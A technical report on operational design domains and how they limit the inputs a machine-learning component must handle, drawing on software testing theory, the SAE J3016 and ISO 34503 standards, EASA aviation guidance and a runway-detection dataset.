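# Operational design domains as a limit on the inputs a learned component must handle

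## Known inputs in classical software assurance, and the argument for restoring them

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers have designed a system to work in. For a driverless shuttle, it might be the mapped roads of one town, in daylight, at up to 40 km/h, in nothing worse than light rain. The term comes from automated driving. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) describes how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency adapted the concept to cover a single component built with machine learning, such as the part of a landing system that finds the runway in a camera image.

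An ODD restricts where and when a system runs, which indirectly restricts the data its software receives. This matters for machine learning because the usual methods of showing that a program is safe depend on knowing in advance what data the program can receive.

### What a known input makes possible

The known-input premise is that a program's specification lists the permitted inputs, and the program rejects all others or handles them safely. For example, the specification for an aircraft routine that takes an airspeed and returns a flap setting might permit only whole numbers from 0 to 400 knots. If a broken sensor delivers −5 or 900, the routine rejects the value and uses a safe default.

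Much of software assurance, including proof, depends on a stated range of inputs. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R. It means that if the assertion P, called the precondition, holds before program Q starts, the assertion R will hold when Q finishes (provided it does finish). For the flap routine, P is 0 ≤ v ≤ 400, and R might be that the flap angle lies between 0 and 40 degrees. A proof of that statement covers all 401 speeds at once, and no proof is needed for 900 knots. Programmers can also put the precondition into the code itself. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, give an example in the programming language Eiffel, where a single line requires that a value not exceed a named maximum. The computer can run that line as a check on every call.

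Testing depends just as much on the premise that the inputs are known. An engineer could test all 401 values of one airspeed input, but ten such inputs have about 10^26 combinations, so testers need a reason to believe that a few will be enough. Developers of airborne software follow a guidance document, DO-178C, under which they test numerical inputs using valid "equivalence classes" and boundary values, and then test robustness using invalid values. *Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020), written for the US Navy, defines such a class as a group of inputs for which testing one member is as good as testing any other. It proposes treating two inputs as equivalent when they drive the program along the same code path. That relation puts every possible input in exactly one group, so testers can cover every group by testing one input from each.

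Suppose the flap routine sets full flaps below 150 knots, half flaps from 150 to 250 and none above that. This gives three valid classes, which 100, 200 and 300 knots can represent. Boundary tests add 0, 149, 150, 250, 251 and 400, since programmers easily write "less than" where they meant "at most". Robustness tests add −1 and 401, for a total of eleven tests. NASA's software engineering handbook similarly advises testing the limits and some middle values of any input with a range, and gives the example of a pressure that must lie between 25 and 45.

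Cantone's relation can group inputs that work with inputs that fail. If the half-flap branch squares the speed and stores the result in a 16-bit signed integer, whose largest value is 32,767, then 181 knots works (32,761) and 182 knots overflows (33,124), though both take the same path. A tester who picked 160 knots to represent the class would miss the fault, but the boundary test at 250 knots would find it. In classical testing, one technique often catches what another misses, and engineers can read the code to see what might still go wrong inside a class.

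*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) argues that a finite list of requirements, each with its normal-range and robustness tests, makes testing feasible where exhaustive testing is not. Engineers then measure which parts of the code those tests never ran, because such code may do something nobody asked for. A decision with 36 true-or-false inputs has 2^36 combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 tests a second. Modified condition/decision coverage requires testers to show only that each input can change the outcome by itself, which takes as few as 37 tests.

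The premise can fail in ordinary code too. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the fault to Ariane 4 navigation software that converted a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer too small to hold it. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in such conversions, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a wide margin. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster, and its backup and active navigation units shut down within a twentieth of a second of each other.

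The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification for its inertial reference system. The specification also did not state the system's operating restrictions. The board argued that every mission-critical device should come with such a statement, which is close to asking for an ODD. Jézéquel and Meyer think an explicit precondition would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because reviewers would have checked every call against it. Once someone sees the need for such a precondition, it is easy to write for an input that is a single number.

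### Why a camera image resists the same treatment

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from data through machine learning, rather than from explicit rules written by engineers. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a neural network that searches each image from a forward-facing camera on a taxiing aircraft for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. Other software then decides whether to warn the crew, based on a series of images.

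The trained model is a function f from an input space X (here, the images) to an output space Y (the detections). During training, an algorithm adjusts f until its outputs fit a collection of examples. The aim is for the model to generalise, meaning that it also gives correct outputs for images outside that collection. After training, f is fixed and always gives the same output for the same image, so randomness is not the difficulty. The model is correct if f(x) = g(x) for every x in X, where g is the true relation between images and signs, which is usually unknown.

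X is also very large. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the number of possible colour images of just 256 by 256 pixels as 16,777,216^(256×256), which has more than 470,000 digits.

The classical tools are much less effective on images, which is a bigger problem than the number of possible inputs. Even ten airspeeds have more combinations than anyone can test. Each pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, so a range check on those numbers passes every possible image. That includes scenes nobody foresaw, such as a No Entry sign reflected in a wet taxiway or one lying on the back of a maintenance truck.

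Equivalence classes don't work well for image networks either. A typical image network performs the same sequence of arithmetic for every image, so under Cantone's relation all images form one class and a single test would be enough, which is absurd. One could instead treat every internal unit that switches on or off as a branch, but a network with n such units then has up to 2^n paths, where n is in the thousands or millions. Boundaries are also harder to find than the one between 149 and 150 knots on a line, because "sign" and "no sign" meet somewhere in a space of 196,608 dimensions, one for each number in the image.

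The underlying problem is the lack of a complete specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of pedestrians, a category that rules can define only in part, so examples must cover the rest. Yet ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) takes a similar view of learned components in general, arguing that it is impossible to list the correct output for every possible input except in the most trivial applications.

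*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) compares conventional code for the sine function with a learned version. The conventional methods work well because the input is one number and the function is smooth and repeats every 2π. The learned version is hard to certify even on this easy task, and machine learning is most useful on problems that have none of these advantages. Dario and colleagues say that, in most cases, engineers use learned models *because* they cannot specify the operating domain well. If that is right, machine learning is mostly used where the premise that inputs are known is hardest to satisfy.

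### The training distribution

Machine learning relies on a statistical assumption instead of a specification. Practitioners assume that the training examples and the inputs in operation are drawn from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the "closed-world assumption" in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. If it holds, the error rate on independent test images is a fair estimate of the error rate in service.

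Pai gives the failure probability of a model as

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr_X(x), summed over all x in X,

where y is the correct answer for x, 1_f(x) equals 1 if the model answers wrongly on x and 0 otherwise, and Pr_X(x) is the probability of meeting x. In words: add up the probabilities of all the images that the model gets wrong. Half of this formula describes the network and the other half describes the airport. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network misses 1 per cent of signs in clear air and 30 per cent in fog. Where fog makes up 2 per cent of the images with signs, it misses about 1.6 per cent overall. Where fog makes up 40 per cent, it misses 12.6 per cent, and nothing in the network has changed.

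Operating conditions can drift away from the training data in ordinary ways. Hodge and colleagues mention a camera that starts to blur, fog thicker than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads but imported into Britain. The training set may also be unbalanced from the start, because some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to record. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* adds that safety-critical cases are often rare, so even a representative sample may contain too few of them. It concludes that a training set cannot replace a specification, because a training set is a finite list, while a specification can define the correct output for infinitely many inputs.

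### The argument in five premises

Nobody can list the acceptable images, so the ODD lists the conditions in which the camera takes them: certain airports, daylight, visibility above one kilometre, and taxiing at up to 30 knots. If limiting those conditions also limits the images, the component again has something like the known input range of 0 to 400.

1. The domain description names every condition that matters. If low sun on a wet taxiway defeats the network and the description has no entry for it, the description sets no limit there. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, see the main difficulty in combinations. The range of a single parameter can be quite evident. How parameters depend on one another, as landing speed depends on weather and visibility, can be almost impossible to define beforehand.

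2. Engineers can translate the conditions into a set of inputs. "Visibility above one kilometre" is a statement about the air, and the network receives pixels. Dario and colleagues define the domain at the level of images as the set of all images that comply with the specified ODD. The premise is that somebody can tell which images those are.

3. The data cover that set. Hodge and colleagues want data that are complete with respect to the domain, relevant (with nothing from outside it), accurate and suitably balanced. A domain that includes light snow needs pictures of snow. Nothing guarantees them, since in theory the training distribution and the domain are unrelated.

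4. Results on the data carry over to the untested rest. This premise takes over the work of the equivalence class. In the flap routine, 200 knots could stand for 201 because an engineer could read the code and see that it treats both alike. Something else has to justify letting one foggy image stand for another.

5. The system detects departures from the domain in time and handles them safely, for instance by stopping or by handing over to a person. Here the range check returns in a new form. It has to be quick. In Pai's example the aircraft taxies at up to 15.4 metres a second, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the system may have to pick out a sign from 85 metres away. Reaction and maximum braking use up about 66 of those metres. That leaves little more than a second, and any check on whether the image is fit to use has to fit into it.

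Therefore the learned component faces a known input space, and engineers can reason about it much as they reason about the airspeed routine.

The argument needs all five premises. A flawless domain description is little use if the training images come from a different kind of airport, and ample data do not protect an aircraft that has taxied into fog thicker than the domain allows. Each premise also needs its own test because each rests on a different kind of evidence. The tests follow the order of the premises, starting with what the standards require a domain description to contain.

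## How SAE J3016 and ISO 34503 define an operational design domain

Engineers mostly rely on two standards to describe a road vehicle's operational design domain. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines the term and relates it to the levels of driving automation. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) lists attributes, which are named conditions such as rainfall or road type, and provides a format for combining them. Both standards are relevant to the first premise, that the description names every condition that matters.

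### The definition in J3016

In J3016, an ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The conditions can restrict the environment, geography and time of day. They can also require certain road features to be present, such as clear lane markings, or absent, such as construction work. One of J3016's examples is a driverless vehicle that may run only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

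The word "designed" makes the ODD a statement of intent. The manufacturer sets its limits, and may do so for commercial as well as technical reasons. The ODD is a precondition P in Hoare's notation, but J3016 imposes no requirements, so the manufacturer need not show that the vehicle copes everywhere inside the domain.

The definition also leaves the list of conditions open with the words "including, but not limited to". But SAE International says that a feature has exactly one ODD, however many conditions make it up, and that the feature works as designed only when all of them hold. For example, a foggy night is outside a domain that covers day and night in fair weather.

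### Levels of automation, and leaving the domain

J3016 sorts features into six levels according to who performs the driving task (steering, controlling speed and watching the road) and who takes over when the feature can no longer do its part.

| Level | Who drives | Who responds at the edge of the domain | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | Driver | Limited |
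| 2 | Driver supervises, while the system steers and controls speed | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | A person who takes over on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | No designed edge | Unlimited |

A system's automation level alone is a poor guide to how hard the system is to build. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because so little can happen there. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. For this reason, SAE International asks for the level and the ODD together and calls the pair a "usage specification".

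Level 5 is "unlimited" only in the sense that the vehicle must cope with all road conditions in its region of the world that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. In a white-out snowstorm or on glare ice, it may pull over and wait. A vehicle that stays inside the United States for purely legal or business reasons still counts as Level 5. Because the limit depends on human ability, it is far harder to turn into ranges that a computer can check than "daylight" or "25 mph". It therefore offers little support for an assurance argument that relies on restricting inputs.

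At Levels 1 and 2, the driver judges whether conditions suit the feature. Level 3 and 4 features must monitor their own limits and must not start outside them. When a Level 3 system is about to leave its domain, it alerts a person to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, which means a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

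J3016 permits the system to operate outside its domain for as long as this fallback takes. During that time, the learned components may receive images that the domain was meant to exclude, and the vehicle may still need those components to stop safely.

It is not always clear when a vehicle has left its domain. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines disappear briefly, the feature carries on using, for example, a digital map or the vehicle ahead, and this need not count as leaving the domain. When they disappear for longer, it asks the person to take over. The flap routine could reject 901 knots immediately, but missing lane lines become unacceptable only after a delay, and J3016 leaves the length of that delay for the system to determine.

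### The attributes in ISO 34503

J3016 deliberately gives little detail about what an ODD should contain. BSI, the British standards body, was the first to supply that detail, in *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), known as PAS 1883. PAS 1883 informed ISO 34503, which was published in August 2023 and applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4. BSI then rewrote PAS 1883 as *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to using the ISO standard.

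In mid-2026, ISO still listed the first edition of ISO 34503, and the April 2021 text of J3016 was still current. But ISO has marked its technically equivalent version of J3016, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, for revision.

ISO 34503 sorts attributes into three classes:

- **Scenery** is everything with a fixed position. It includes road types, curves, slopes, junctions and signs, and lane markings that may be clear, blurred, temporary or absent. It also includes zones, such as a school zone or an "urban canyon" between tall buildings. A bridge that opens for ships is scenery, because its state changes but its location doesn't.
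- **Environmental conditions** cover air temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, and light. Wireless connectivity belongs here too.
- **Dynamic elements** are whatever moves: other road users, and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

Developers may add their own attributes if they justify them, place them correctly in the hierarchy and state how to measure them.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) objects to calling the list of attributes an "ODD taxonomy". An ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever engineers change the sensors or the design. The list stays the same because it is a vocabulary for describing operating conditions in general. A developer who confuses the two may work through every heading in ISO 34503 and wrongly assume that describing the conditions has shown which of them make a particular network fail.

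ISO 34503 lets whoever writes the ODD choose the level of detail, but including a broad attribute also includes everything beneath it, so a short description can cover more conditions than a long one. A developer who includes "rainfall" without a limit has included cloudbursts. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, which ISO 34503 gives as less than 2.5 mm an hour, the developer has to say so.

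### The vehicle's domain and the town's conditions

ISO 34503 uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions where a vehicle will run, such as those in the town a shuttle will serve. These may differ from the conditions the vehicle was designed for. The "current operational domain" is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

ISO 34503 is inconsistent about whether the target domain or the ODD is larger. According to one passage, the target domain often contains the ODD, but according to another two paragraphs later, the ODD is expected to contain the target domain. They probably differ because the second passage treats the target domain as a requirement. For example, a council buying a shuttle service would like an ODD that covers the whole town in all its weather, but the available shuttles may cover less. The system then needs extra safety measures for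 any town conditions outside its ODD.

ISO 34503 also acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain, which implies that the first premise is never strictly true. Its remedy is to define the boundary objectively and build in fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle crosses it. This works only for conditions that somebody has named. Other conditions have no defined boundary for the vehicle to detect, so nothing triggers the fallback.

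While driving, the system compares current conditions with those named in the ODD. Developers have to define each attribute so that the system can determine whether it is still inside the ODD, and the system should detect an approaching boundary early enough to act. During trials, a safety operator may do the monitoring instead. ISO 34503 does not set requirements for monitoring the attributes, so it leaves others to decide, for example, how accurately and how often the vehicle must measure rain.

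### A shuttle's domain written out

An ODD in ISO's format consists of human-readable statements that include a condition, exclude one, or make one depend on another. The boundaries they set must be objective. ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, has published a machine-readable counterpart called OpenODD. It can express a domain in several forms, including spreadsheets and a language for writing driving scenarios. One aim is to let a program check a test or a recorded drive against the domain.

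Here is a short ODD for the low-speed town shuttle from the start of this report. Most of its figures are invented. "Restrictive" means that anything the ODD does not mention is outside the domain.

*Mode: restrictive. Attributes: ISO 34503.*

1. Include the geo-fenced area "town loop".
2. Exclude road works and other temporary road structures.
3. Include the period from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset.
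4. Include rainfall from 0 to below 2.5 mm/h.
5. Exclude snowfall.
6. Include air temperatures from 3 to 35 °C.
7. Include cars, vans, buses, cyclists and pedestrians.
8. Include shuttle speeds from 0 to 40 km/h.
9. If rainfall is above 0, include only shuttle speeds up to 25 km/h.

In the concept paper that preceded OpenODD, ASAM treats an ODD as a rule that assigns true or false to every combination of attribute values. Without statement 9, the allowed values of rainfall r and speed v would form a rectangle, 0 ≤ r < 2.5 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 40. Statement 9 excludes part of this rectangle, so a speed of 35 km/h and rain of 1 mm/h are allowed separately but not together. ISO gives a similar example, with limits of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. The format can therefore express the dependence between conditions that worried Christensen and colleagues, provided that whoever writes the ODD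 knows about it.

### Rain, a closed street and an unmentioned wind

If drizzle begins while the shuttle is travelling at 40 km/h, statement 9 immediately puts it outside its domain until it slows to 25 km/h. That takes about four seconds with gentle braking at 1 m/s². If the rain then reaches 2.5 mm/h, the shuttle has to stop somewhere safe.

Rainfall is a rate, so someone must choose the period over which to measure it, even though the written boundary treats the change as instantaneous. At 2.5 mm/h, a gauge that registers rain in steps of 0.2 mm needs almost five minutes to record one step, and the shuttle covers 2 km in that time. ISO lets developers add an allowance to the boundary, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, which would also cover the four seconds of braking. The scope of BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes detailed examples of how to describe rain and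 wind in space and time, which suggests that the ISO text alone left users unsure.

Suppose a water main bursts and workers close a street on the loop. The street is on the map, but statement 2 excludes road works, so the closure is outside the domain. The shuttle's sensors may not detect the closure until the shuttle arrives.

If the developer had omitted statement 2, the closure would be inside the ODD, because ISO's rule for zones includes everything inside an included zone unless the text explicitly excludes it. The shuttle would then have to cope with the closure, though a vehicle may need help to proceed even within its ODD. In a similar case in J3016, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced road works within its ODD, reports that it cannot proceed, and receives a new path from a remote assistant.

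The shuttle's ODD also has no entry for wind, although ISO's list of attributes does. ISO allows developers to leave out attributes that are not relevant, depending on the format of the definition. In ASAM's permissive mode, anything left out is allowed, so the manufacturer has claimed that the shuttle can drive in any wind, including a hurricane. In restrictive mode, anything left out is forbidden. Taken literally, this means the shuttle could never run, because there is always some wind speed, even if it is zero. One of ASAM's proposed notations solves this by restricting each unmentioned attribute to its default value. If the default for wind is "calm", the shuttle may not run in a moderate breeze.

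Restrictive mode is clearly better for a safety argument. If an author forgets to list a condition such as wind, some service is lost, and passengers will probably complain the first time it happens. In permissive mode, the same omission adds an untested condition to the domain and may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. But the zone rule weakens the protection that restrictive mode gives. If the loop contains a level crossing that the author forgot, restrictive mode suggests that the crossing is outside the domain, while the zone rule puts it inside. Careful authors would therefore list such features individually.

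Neither mode helps with a condition that is missing from the list of attributes itself. ASAM's concept paper requires an ODD to be complete only relative to the list it uses, and notes BSI's comment in PAS 1883 that no such list can be exhaustive. The restrictive rule could not sensibly exclude every unlisted feature, because that would rule out every street for features such as the colour of its front doors.

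### Scenarios, use cases and safety requirements

An ODD specifies operating conditions, such as "rainfall below 2.5 mm/h", while a scenario also describes what road users do in those conditions. For example, a cyclist overtakes the shuttle in light rain and then brakes. Many scenarios can take place within the same ODD, and testers also write scenarios that lie outside it.

ISO makes the ODD an input to scenario-based testing. Testers derive scenarios from the ODD, then check which parts of it the full set misses. Tests should cover operation inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, including a check that the system does not start when outside. For the shuttle, this could mean trials at 2, 2.4 and 3 mm/h of rain, much like the boundary and robustness tests for the flap routine. ISO 34503 does not give the basic test procedures for individual attributes.

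A use case describes what somebody wants the system to do, such as using a shuttle to carry patients from the railway station to the hospital. If some of those journeys fall outside the shuttle's ODD, for instance because they take place after dark, either the service or the shuttle has to change.

A safety requirement states what the system must or must not do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example that an automated vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². An ODD specifies where such a requirement has to hold, so a shuttle can stay inside its ODD and still break the requirement.

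Khlaaf's main proposal is to use ODDs for AI systems other than vehicles, including general-purpose models that handle text and images. She argues that such a model has too many possible applications for assessors to evaluate its risks in general. They should assess each intended use separately, as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs. Her taxonomy has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represent darker skin.

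This is a good way to search for hazards, because most of the categories help an assessor ask who could be harmed and how. It differs from the shuttle's ODD in that few of the categories are conditions a system could measure during operation and use to reject an input.

### Conditions around the vehicle and data inside it

Even a perfect ODD in ISO's format would describe only the world around the vehicle. The images that reach the network also depend on the lens, the exposure time and any drops of water on the glass. Two shuttles with the same ODD can drive down the same street in the same drizzle, but if only one has its camera behind a wiper, their networks will receive quite different images.

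ISO 34503 states that weather can affect the sensors, and an informative annex discusses adding conditions inside the vehicle. But the standard's three classes contain no attribute for blur, contrast or the number of pixels a distant pedestrian occupies. Aviation guidance goes further by defining a domain for the learned component itself.

The difference matters even when the camera works perfectly. A delivery van on the town loop might have a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors. The van is an ordinary vehicle on a permitted street, in daylight and dry weather, so the scene satisfies every condition in the shuttle's ODD, even though the network's training data may have included nothing like it.

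## From a description of conditions to the inputs a component receives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses two domains where J3016 has one. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), an EASA concept paper for companies seeking approval for AI in aviation, uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of a whole system and "operational design domain" for those of the machine-learning constituent alone. This constituent consists of one or more trained models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

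EASA added the lower level because the conditions that engineers record for a whole system are not detailed enough to guide the choice of training data. An applicant lists the parameters of the constituent's domain and traces them to parameters of the system's domain, though some have no counterpart there, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera's images or the blur that vibration causes. The constituent's limits may also be narrower than the system's, for example because the aircraft can fly in weather in which the model does not perform well enough. In exceptional cases they are wider, because this can improve the model's performance.

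This provides a place to specify the blur and contrast that ISO 34503 leaves out, but EASA gives no method for working out how much contrast a runway has in mist. It expects industry standards to specify how applicants define the parameters, and experts to review the finished list for correctness and completeness. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, likewise finds "only limited guidance" on moving from assumptions about the system to evidence about the constituent.

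The rules are still being developed, and the concept paper is not binding. In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act with NPA 2025-07, a notice proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the notice as the first of two, with the second planned for 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for ten weeks of comments. This issue adds systems that work with a remote human user or without one. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) still called the issue "proposed".

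SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have been writing the main industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still unpublished in mid-2024, when *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applied the standard's approach to a landing system.

### Mach number and altitude at take-off

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), members of the same joint committee, show how to derive a model's domain from an aircraft's. They start with a flight envelope, the set of combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) at which an aircraft must work. They assign the take-off part, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet, to a machine-learning constituent. The lower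 altitude limit is negative because a few airfields, such as one beside the Dead Sea, are below sea level. In the example, too few take-offs from such airfields have been recorded to train on, so the model's own domain starts at 0 feet.

The constituent must still handle a take-off from 1,000 feet below sea level. It must keep that input from reaching the model, and can send the input to an alternative function. Narrowing the model's domain therefore adds a written requirement for another part of the system.

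Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data that can turn up in operation by their relation to the domain.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data from the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, and this can happen | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
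| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, and this cannot happen | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, after a scaling error turned 20,000 into 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the domain only because its description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than the training data came from |

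A point's category depends on whether it is judged against the model's domain or the constituent's. Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, because the constituent's domain extends down to −1,300 feet.

Different mistakes in the description have different consequences. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to include these aircraft but ended the domain at Mach 0.4 instead of perhaps Mach 0.5, the first cargo flight will produce an outlier. A range check catches the outlier immediately, but the mistake still reduces service. An inlier passes the range check, but the system can detect it by comparing the reading with one from an independent source.

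Novelty is much harder to deal with. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model trained on data from cooler days then receives a Mach number and an altitude that are both within limits, but gives an answer suited to different conditions. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, it answers as though for Mach 0.225 instead of 0.3. Temperature alone could hardly cause so large a difference, since air at 14,000 feet would have to reach about 190 °C. Air 30 °C warmer than usual would lower Mach 0.3 to about 0.28. The effect is still real, and a description with only two parameters cannot reveal it.

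The van with a life-size cyclist on its doors is novelty data for the shuttle. Monitoring during operation may not reveal such data either. Kaakai and colleagues argue that if engineers had known which feature to look for, they would have added it to the domain's parameters, and the data would no longer be novel. A check on outputs sometimes catches the problem because the model's answer is so far out of range. Otherwise, the only way to guard against it is to identify the parameters thoroughly during development.

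The flight envelope therefore shows how the first premise can fail even when a domain has clear numerical limits. It also makes the second premise seem easier to establish than it is. Mach number and altitude are both the operating conditions and the model's inputs, so limiting the conditions automatically limits the inputs. This is not true of a camera, whose images are different from the operating conditions.

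### The landing cone and the images taken inside it

Cappi and colleagues study a system that uses a camera in an aircraft's nose to work out the aircraft's position during landing. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners, and the system calculates the position from the corners using conventional geometry. For the first stage, they use the Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD) data set, which combines computer-generated images with frames from real landing videos.

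They define the system's domain with a landing cone, which limits three numbers for the aircraft's position and three for its attitude. The lateral and vertical path angles describe how far the aircraft is to one side of the approach line and how high it is. Yaw, pitch and roll describe which way it is pointing and how it is banked. Two years later, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the cone because sampling from the first one had produced unrealistic landings.

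| Parameter | Cappi and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the runway threshold |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | −3° to 3° |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | −1.8° to −5.2° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | −24° to 24°, or −18.5° to 18.5° within 2,500 m |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
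| Roll | −10° to 10° | −30° to 30°, then −15° to 15° within 4,500 m and −10° to 10° within 2,500 m |

At 3 nautical miles, the 2024 cone is about 780 metres wide and 155 metres high. At its near end, about 150 metres from the aiming point, it is 21 metres wide and 4 metres high.

For their own experiment, Dario and colleagues put the cone into a four-part ODD:

1. The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline and the row of stripes at its start.
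2. The aircraft is inside the landing cone of only one runway.
3. The whole runway is visible in the image.
4. It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other adverse weather.

Some of these limits come from the available tools more than from any plan for the aircraft. Cappi and colleagues required a single runway because an object detector cannot tell which of two parallel runways the pilot means to use. They required good weather because Google Earth Studio, which generated their images, has no bad weather or realistic night scenes. They then added these restrictions to the domain of the whole system. The weather limit became unnecessary when they later added Microsoft Flight Simulator as a second source of images. The restriction to one runway excludes airports with two or more, which handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic according to Bougacha and colleagues.

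The next step is to turn the four parts into a set of images. Cappi and colleagues first define this set as the infinite set of all images that a camera could capture during landings on an extremely large set of runways. They call this definition unexploitable, since nobody can check a data set against it.

Geometry does better. Suppose a point on the ground lies Z metres ahead of the camera and X metres to the right of its axis. Its horizontal position in the image is

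u = u₀ + f · X / Z,

where u₀ is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. The images in the 2026 version of LARD are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, which makes f about 887. A runway 45 metres wide and 6,000 metres away is then about seven pixels across. Applying the same calculation to all four corners, for every permitted position and attitude, gives every place, size and shape that the runway can have in the image. The 2024 limits on pitch, for instance, keep it away from the very top and bottom. For these six conditions, the second premise holds up well in one direction, from conditions to images.

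The conversion does not work in reverse, because multiplying X and Z by the same number leaves u unchanged. A runway 60 metres wide and 4,000 metres long, seen from 4 nautical miles, has practically the same outline as one 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long seen from 3 nautical miles. The larger runway is outside the 2024 cone and the smaller one is just inside it. Their outlines are too similar to tell them apart, so enforcing the distance limit requires another source of information, such as satellite navigation.

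Weather conditions don't correspond neatly to properties of an image. Cappi and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that must work from −5 to 40 °C, in mist or bright sun, and suggest expressing the weather as ranges of contrast and brightness. But air temperature barely shows in an image. Mist lowers contrast, and so do worn paint and a dirty lens, so a contrast range wide enough to include the permitted mist also includes images taken through a dirty lens, which is not a permitted condition.

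In general, an image is x = h(c, u), where c is the listed conditions and u is now everything else that affects the picture, such as tyre marks and parked aircraft. The set of images in the domain contains h(c, u) for every permitted c and every possible u, so one set of conditions allows countless images. Different pairs of c and u can also produce the same image, so we cannot always tell from x whether c was permitted.

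### A data set with a third of its images outside

Dario and colleagues checked LARD's 12,212 synthetic training images against the six numbers of the cone and found only 7,868 inside the cone, about 64 per cent. They removed the other 4,344 before training their own network. They could not check the weather or lighting, because the information stored with each image does not include them.

The check was easy in this case, taking six comparisons per image, because the program that generated the images specifically for this task had stored the aircraft's position and attitude with each one. The same check is impossible on LARD's real footage, because the videos come with a time to landing but no distance.

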